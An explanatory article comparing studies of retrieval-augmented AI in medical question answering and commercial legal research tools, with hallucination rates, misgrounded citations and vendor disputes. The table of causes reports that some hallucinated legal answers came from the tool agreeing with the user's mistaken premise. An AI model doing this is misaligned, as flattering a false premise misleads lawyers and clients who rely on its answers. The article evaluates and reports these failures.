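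In one case, the question was whether poison ivy can spread from person to person. The search returned text about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama described the character. This is the same failure as fetching the record of another company also called Marrowby Instruments.

Other passages were on the right subject but didn't fit the question. GPT-4o correctly treated a blood level of the hormone prolactin of 28 ng/mL as normal until a retrieved passage gave 25 as the upper limit. When someone asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models explained without retrieval how long a person stays ill. With retrieval, they described the length of the flu season, because the passages were about trends in the population.

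Irrelevant passages misled Llama more than GPT-4o. Llama's statements were true 94% of the time when they cited relevant passages and 86% of the time when they cited irrelevant ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97% and 95%. A stronger model can often write a true sentence but cite an irrelevant source, and these factuality scores don't count that as an error.

### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

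The researchers tested two remedies on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions. One was a filter, a version of Llama that they trained on the experts' judgments to remove irrelevant passages. In tests on the experts' labels, the filter kept 66% of the relevant passages, but 41% of the passages it kept were irrelevant. GPT-4o without special training kept only 32% of the relevant passages.

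The other remedy rewrites the search query. The model first answers the question from memory, and the software searches with that answer instead of the question. This can help because an exam question may list a dozen symptoms without naming the disease, which the draft answer names. With rewritten queries, the share of passages that the filter judged relevant rose from 13% to 32%.

Here are Llama's accuracy scores with 32 passages:

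| Question set | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Filter and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The largest reported gain was 12 points over no retrieval, on MedMCQA, but plain retrieval with 32 passages accounted for nine of those points. MedQA is better evidence for the remedies, because there they turned retrieval's 3.6-point loss into a 6.8-point gain. GPT-4o gained at most 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It had no significant gain on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval.

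Rewriting the query suits medicine, where even a small model knows a lot about common diseases. It could misdirect the search when the model doesn't know the entity. If the model's draft wrongly describes Marrowby as a maker of surgical tools, the software will search for surgical tools.

### Two tests for a legal answer

Courts have punished several lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Companies that sell legal databases responded with tools that retrieve real cases, and advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these tools on 202 questions in spring 2024. One was Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis. The other two were from Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the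 study also put the questions to GPT-4 without retrieval.

The questions covered general points of law, rules that differ between courts or had recently changed, and simple facts about cases, and some had a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't pick ones the tools got wrong.

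They graded whether each answer was correct and then, if it was, whether the cited source supported it. For example, a tool might correctly answer that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and cite *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that established the right. If it instead cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the answer would be "misgrounded", meaning true but not supported by its source.

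An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited sources that didn't support it, and as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. This standard is stricter than checking whether an answer matches the retrieved documents. An answer that perfectly summarises a case from the wrong state still fails, because that case isn't the law the user asked about.

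### Real cases behind false claims

A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it and finding nothing, but a search won't catch a real case cited for a claim it doesn't support. The link in the answer opens a genuine court opinion, often on the right subject, so the lawyer has to read the opinion, work out what the court decided and check whether a later court overruled it. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the researchers' own summary, suggests that such citations may be worse than invented cases because they look authoritative.

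Westlaw's tool, for example, misstated the outcome of *Doo v. Packwood*, a 1968 California case about a condition in a property sale that banned a grocery store from the building. The tool presented the case as one in which the ban was "potentially inequitable and unenforceable", but that was the trial court's finding, which the appeal court reversed. A lawyer who opened the case would find the grocery store, the ban and a finding that it was unenforceable, and might stop reading there.

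Many of the other errors also came from confusing who said what in a court opinion. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, Westlaw's tool reported that the court had recognised players' full rights in the things they created, but the passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars as still valid and cited the case that had overturned it.

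Lexis+ AI also failed on an entity that doesn't exist. It was asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but another judge wrote the opinion, and hardly any court has cited it. Magesh and colleagues think the search matched the words "judge" and "Luther", a party's surname. Declining to answer would have been easy to justify, since no record of the judge existed, but the tool had a real document in its prompt and based its answer on that.

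### Error rates by tool

The last column leaves out incomplete answers, and shows hallucinated answers as a share of the rest:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three tools. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that general chatbots hallucinated 58–82% of the time, but it used a different set of legal questions, so those figures can't serve as the baseline here.

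Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it so often gave no complete answer. Magesh and colleagues found that when it and Westlaw's tool answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of both tools' advantage over GPT-4 may therefore have come from answering less often.

At the earlier penalty of four points per wrong answer, all three tools would score lower than a tool that declined every question. Lexis+ AI would score higher only if the penalty were below about 3.8 points, and the other two only if it were below about 1.2 or 1.3.

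Answer length explains part of the difference in hallucination rate between Lexis and Westlaw. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise from 17% to about 26% at Westlaw's length, closing roughly half of the gap.

The researchers also looked for the causes of each hallucinated answer by comparing it with the documents that the tool had retrieved. An answer could have several:

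| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source doesn't apply (wrong court, wrong law or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI would gain most from better search, while Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but misread them. These are informed guesses, because the researchers could see the list of documents but not which parts the model had received.

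Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, this safeguard removes the citation but keeps the false claim, which makes the error harder to find.

### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool, and critics objected at once. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes Greg Lambert, a law firm's head of knowledge services, who urged the researchers to test the actual research tool instead. Thomson Reuters made the same complaint, saying in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for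 researching primary law. The researchers answered that Thomson Reuters had refused their repeated requests for access to the Westlaw product.

The criticism was fair, because a tool that searches only practical guides will fail to answer many questions about case law. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, and they added it to an updated preprint, also titled *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as the product it was meant to replace in the comparison.

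Thomson Reuters replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a third had settled their disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford questions included some that its customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard and don't measure the error rate in everyday use. But they also found high error rates on general research questions, such as those from the bar exam, so unusual questions are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 42% and 90%. Thomson Reuters hasn't published the data behind its figure, so outsiders can't tell whether an answer needed a supporting source to count as accurate.

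LexisNexis also disputed the findings, telling Artificial Lawyer that its own analysis suggested a much lower hallucination rate and that a new version, released in late April, addressed many of the problems. The company stood by its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations", saying that a link lets the user review the source. That promise covers whether the source exists, which was not the main problem in the Stanford tests. About a week later, LexisNexis advertised the same study in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) because its rival had done worse.

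### Since the tests

The legal products have changed a lot. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of its CoCounsel assistant that August. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's review of the Stanford study, warns against applying the study's error rates to these newer tools.

The same kind of error has still turned up in court. In April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, a US appeals court criticised a lawyer over a brief that his staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held that citing real cases did not excuse him. One brief can't establish how often CoCounsel makes such errors.

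Retrieval methods have changed too. The medical systems searched once and then wrote an answer. *SoK*, a survey by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), describes newer systems that, like Google's, can search again with a better query. This could help with the 31% of medical questions for which a single search found nothing relevant. Mishra and colleagues also warn that a mistake in an early step can carry through to later ones. For example, a system that mistook poison ivy for the comic-book character could search several more times and find only information about the character.

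### Why the two results differ

Kim and colleagues gave the same model the same questions with and without passages, so the passages are the likely cause of any consistent change. The legal researchers instead compared finished products with GPT-4. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, but the products also had their own instructions and software, and their makers published few details. The researchers had also told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably led it to guess more. The legal study is therefore evidence that these products made fewer errors than GPT-4 did with that instruction, but not that retrieval alone was responsible.

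Retrieval could also help more in the legal task, because an answer needed a proper source to count as accurate, and a model without a database has to recall its citations from memory. In the medical study, a true statement scored just as well with a bad reference or no reference.

The models' prior knowledge probably matters too. One legal question asked who wrote the opinion in a 1994 patent dispute between two laser companies. Few people have written about that case, so it is unfamiliar to a language model, whereas many medical questions concern common conditions and drugs that appear throughout the training data. This explanation fits the PopQA results, where retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. It also fits the finding that GPT-4o did not improve on the medical tests where it already scored highly. It doesn't explain why Llama, which made far more mistakes from memory, also did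 slightly worse with retrieval on the 200 graded questions.

Poor retrieval explains that better, and it is the only one of these explanations that either study tested experimentally. On MedQA, Llama's accuracy fell with ordinary search results and rose when the researchers improved the query and filtered the passages. The steep fall in errors that Do Rosario and colleagues measured is consistent with this, because nearly all of their documents contained the answer.

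Retrieval probably needs a good search to reduce errors in either field, but the legal results show that a good search isn't enough. Westlaw's tool found the right case, *Doo v. Packwood*, but still reported the decision that the court had reversed.
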